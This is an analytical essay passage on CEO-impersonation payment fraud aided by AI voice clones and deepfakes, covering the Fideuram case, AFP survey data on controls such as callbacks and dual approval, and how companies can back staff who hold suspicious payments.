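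Rank can also weaken the second approval. TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message* describes a fraud that began in February 2026 at Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. The account comes from unnamed sources. Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for help with a large overseas transaction. He then took a call in which the criminals used AI to imitate the voice of a senior partner at a major law firm.

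Fideuram sent €95 million (about $108 million) to accounts in several countries. Its staff later noticed anomalies and alerted the receiving banks, and Fideuram recovered €53 million. The rest apparently ended up in cryptocurrency. No published account links the case to the New York defendants, although the use of a fake chief executive and a fake lawyer is very similar.

TechSpot does not report who approved the transfers, so readers cannot tell whether dual approval at the bank failed or was missing. A second approver who works for the chairman may find it very hard to refuse the chairman's order, so the company should choose someone with a separate reporting line or give the approver an explicit right to refuse.

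Two approvals inside the payment software also do not help if an attacker controls the software. Heaton cites a November 2026 warning from Indian authorities to banks about AI-assisted attackers who were getting into payment systems and sending money to their own accounts. If both approvers' logins work from the same hacked computer, one intruder can supply both approvals.

### What the surveys show about controls

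The best recent figures on how many companies use such controls come from the AFP survey, which gathered 465 responses from corporate treasury staff in January 2026. Truist, a bank that sells fraud protection to businesses, sponsored the survey. Respondents reported which measures their organizations used against business email compromise and rated how well each one worked. The ratings for each measure add up to about 100%, so they seem to come only from organizations that use it.

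| Measure | Organizations using it | Rated effective or very effective |
|---|---|---|
| Policy to verify changes to invoices, bank details and contacts | 96% | 91% |
| Call to the payee on a number from official records | 94% | 94% |
| Senior management sign-off above a set amount | 94% | 84% |
| Ban on starting payments on the basis of an email | 91% | 88% |
| Passcode known only to both parties to a wire | 42% | 78% |
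| Dismissal of staff who repeatedly fail phishing tests | 35% | 61% |

Nearly every organization in the survey says it calls payees back, and respondents rated that measure highest. But the call goes to the company receiving the money, not to the executive who supposedly requested the payment. Although it would expose a false account number for a real supplier, it might not expose an invented deal, because the "payee" may have no official records to look up.

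The survey item closest to dual approval is senior sign-off, which requires approval from someone senior enough rather than from two people. In CEO fraud, the impostor claims to be the most senior person in the company, so a deceived employee may think the sign-off has already happened. This might be one reason respondents rated senior sign-off below callbacks, though they were not asked why.

The published highlights do not compare losses between organizations that use a measure and those that don't, so they cannot show that users lose less. Even with the full data, the comparison would be weak for callbacks, because if 94% of 465 organizations use them, only about 28 do not. Some companies also adopt controls because they have lost money, which would make the controls look less effective than they are.

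Losses remain common despite the controls. Among organizations that experienced payments fraud in 2025, 48% of those with annual revenue under $1 billion lost money, as did 66% of larger ones. These figures include losses from forged checks and other frauds that a callback would not prevent, so they do not measure how often callbacks fail. Overall, 76% of organizations faced attempted or actual fraud, compared with 79% in AFP (2025), a small change that could have many causes.

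Staff also don't always follow the rules they have. AFP's *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026) describes teams that skipped callbacks or asked for confirmation by email, sometimes in the same thread as the request. One organization sent three payments totaling $150,000 to what seemed to be a trusted vendor and recovered $915.

Another company in the survey avoided a loss by accident. Its staff called the phone number in the fraudster's email, and the person who answered confirmed the new bank details. The company's system then failed to update the details correctly, so the payment went to the real client. When the fraudster complained, the company wired the money again, but the wire bounced because the fraudulent account could not accept wires. The company could truthfully have reported in the survey that it made a call and lost nothing.

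AFP reports at least one deepfake fraud that failed, at a company whose "stop, think and ask" policy required further validation. Someone had imitated a chief financial officer on a video call and asked for an urgent payment through WhatsApp. One case does not show how often such policies work, and companies may not know how many such calls they get. In AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026), only 6% of respondents confirmed a deepfake incident, while 40% were unsure whether they had experienced one.

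The same article concludes that "procedure, not perception" is now the best defense, but one of its examples depends heavily on perception. Sumit Advani, a former corporate treasurer, describes a fake wire transfer request sent over Slack. Afterward, the company required new vendors to confirm their bank details on a recorded video call. The recording may help investigators, but an impostor can now fake a face on a call. The method would be much safer if the company arranged the call through contact details it had found independently.

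### Who is to blame when an employee pays

If the charges are true, most of the blame belongs to the people who made the calls. The commentators disagree about how to divide the rest.

Lewis is hardest on the employees. The headline contrasts artificial intelligence with "natural stupidity", and the text below it says that apparently nobody thought to call the real boss. Lewis's advice to hang up and call is sensible, but the published accounts do not establish that nobody tried, and in New York someone evidently did intervene.

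Lewis also gives the best reply to the mockery, by describing employees as "conditioned to follow the boss's orders". It is a little unfair to call people stupid for obeying quickly if their companies taught them to. The column opens with a joke by the film producer Samuel Goldwyn, who wanted employees to tell him the truth "even if it costs them their jobs". An accountant who suspects that the chief executive on the phone is fake is in roughly the same position.

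In a comment under Schneier's post, Clive Robinson asks whether the blame lies with the "running scared or overworked" employee or with the corporate bosses. Robinson offers no evidence, and nothing public shows that the employees who paid were frightened or overworked. Both conditions could plausibly contribute, though, because a frightened employee is less likely to call the chief executive and an overworked one is more likely to approve a payment out of habit.

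The bosses' share of the blame looks larger in the alleged New York scheme, because senior managers decide which employees can send millions of dollars alone and whether anyone else looks at the payment. An employee who ignores a clear rule, with enough time to follow it, deserves more of the blame. But if managers routinely let people skip the callback when a deal is urgent, the written rule does not describe how the company works.

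Fideuram does not fit Robinson's choice because the criminals allegedly deceived its chairman. Molesini resigned in March 2026 without giving a specific reason, and TechSpot suggests that the fraud might explain the resignation. The case is a good reason to apply the same checks to directors as to accounting staff.

Many companies already punish mistakes. In the AFP survey, 84% of organizations retrain or reprimand staff who repeatedly open phishing emails or fail simulated tests, and 35% dismiss them. Dismissal got the lowest rating of the survey's eight measures, and 15% of the organizations that use it called it not very effective or very ineffective.

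The threat of dismissal may make some people more careful, but it may also lead someone who has just sent a suspicious wire to wait until the next day to report it, hoping the deal is real. That delay could be very expensive. Heaton tells companies to call their bank immediately because "minutes matter", and Fideuram recovered more than half of its money after staff raised the alarm. But of the surveyed organizations that experienced fraud, only 30% recovered more than three-quarters of their losses, and 20% recovered nothing.

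### Backing staff who delay a payment

Brinsa and Heaton both want companies to protect employees who hold a payment while someone checks it. Heaton would write this into the payment rules, so that a large, urgent, first-time payment waits for the callback and "nobody gets in trouble for the delay". Brinsa wants the company to back the employee "even if the caller really is the boss". Protection matters most then, because almost any company would thank an employee for stopping a fraud, but an employee who delays a genuine request takes the personal risk of annoying the chief executive.

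The risk exists because delaying a payment affects the employee and the company differently. Suppose a company receives an unexpected request for $5 million, and holding it for checks would cost $20,000 if the deal is real. If the checks reliably catch fraud, the company benefits from waiting whenever the chance of fraud is above about 0.4%, or one in 250. At those odds, 249 out of 250 delays irritate a powerful person for no visible benefit. An employee who expects to suffer for that will pay promptly, even when the company would be better off waiting.

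The result depends on what the delay costs. One day's interest on $5 million at 5% a year is less than $700, but a missed closing date could cost far more, through a contractual penalty or losing the deal to another bidder. A $500,000 delay in the example would be worthwhile only if the chance of fraud were above about 9%. Some requests are suspicious enough to pass that threshold, but many genuine ones are not.

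Companies can avoid most of the delay from verification by checking earlier. Buyers and sellers usually know the closing date of an acquisition well in advance, so the treasurer can confirm the seller's account a week before the payment is due. On the day, the treasurer only has to compare the payment form with the details on file. A surprise request for a large payment within hours is then unusual, so staff can more easily justify holding it. AFP similarly advises companies to set standard payment turnaround times and to look closely at emergency payments.

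A promise to protect staff who delay payments needs limits, because otherwise it could also cover an approver who forgets about a payment for three days. Heaton's version avoids this by protecting the employee only until the callback is done. A company could also require the employee to start the checks at once and tell a named manager, outside the call, that the payment is on hold.

A written promise may not convince an employee who has seen a colleague get into trouble for slowing down a deal. The chief executive can make the promise more believable by telling staff in advance to expect checks on any large request, and by taking the callback politely. The same protection should cover the second approver and the back office. In New York, stopping the wire meant overruling a colleague who had the authority to send it and believed the order came from the chief executive.
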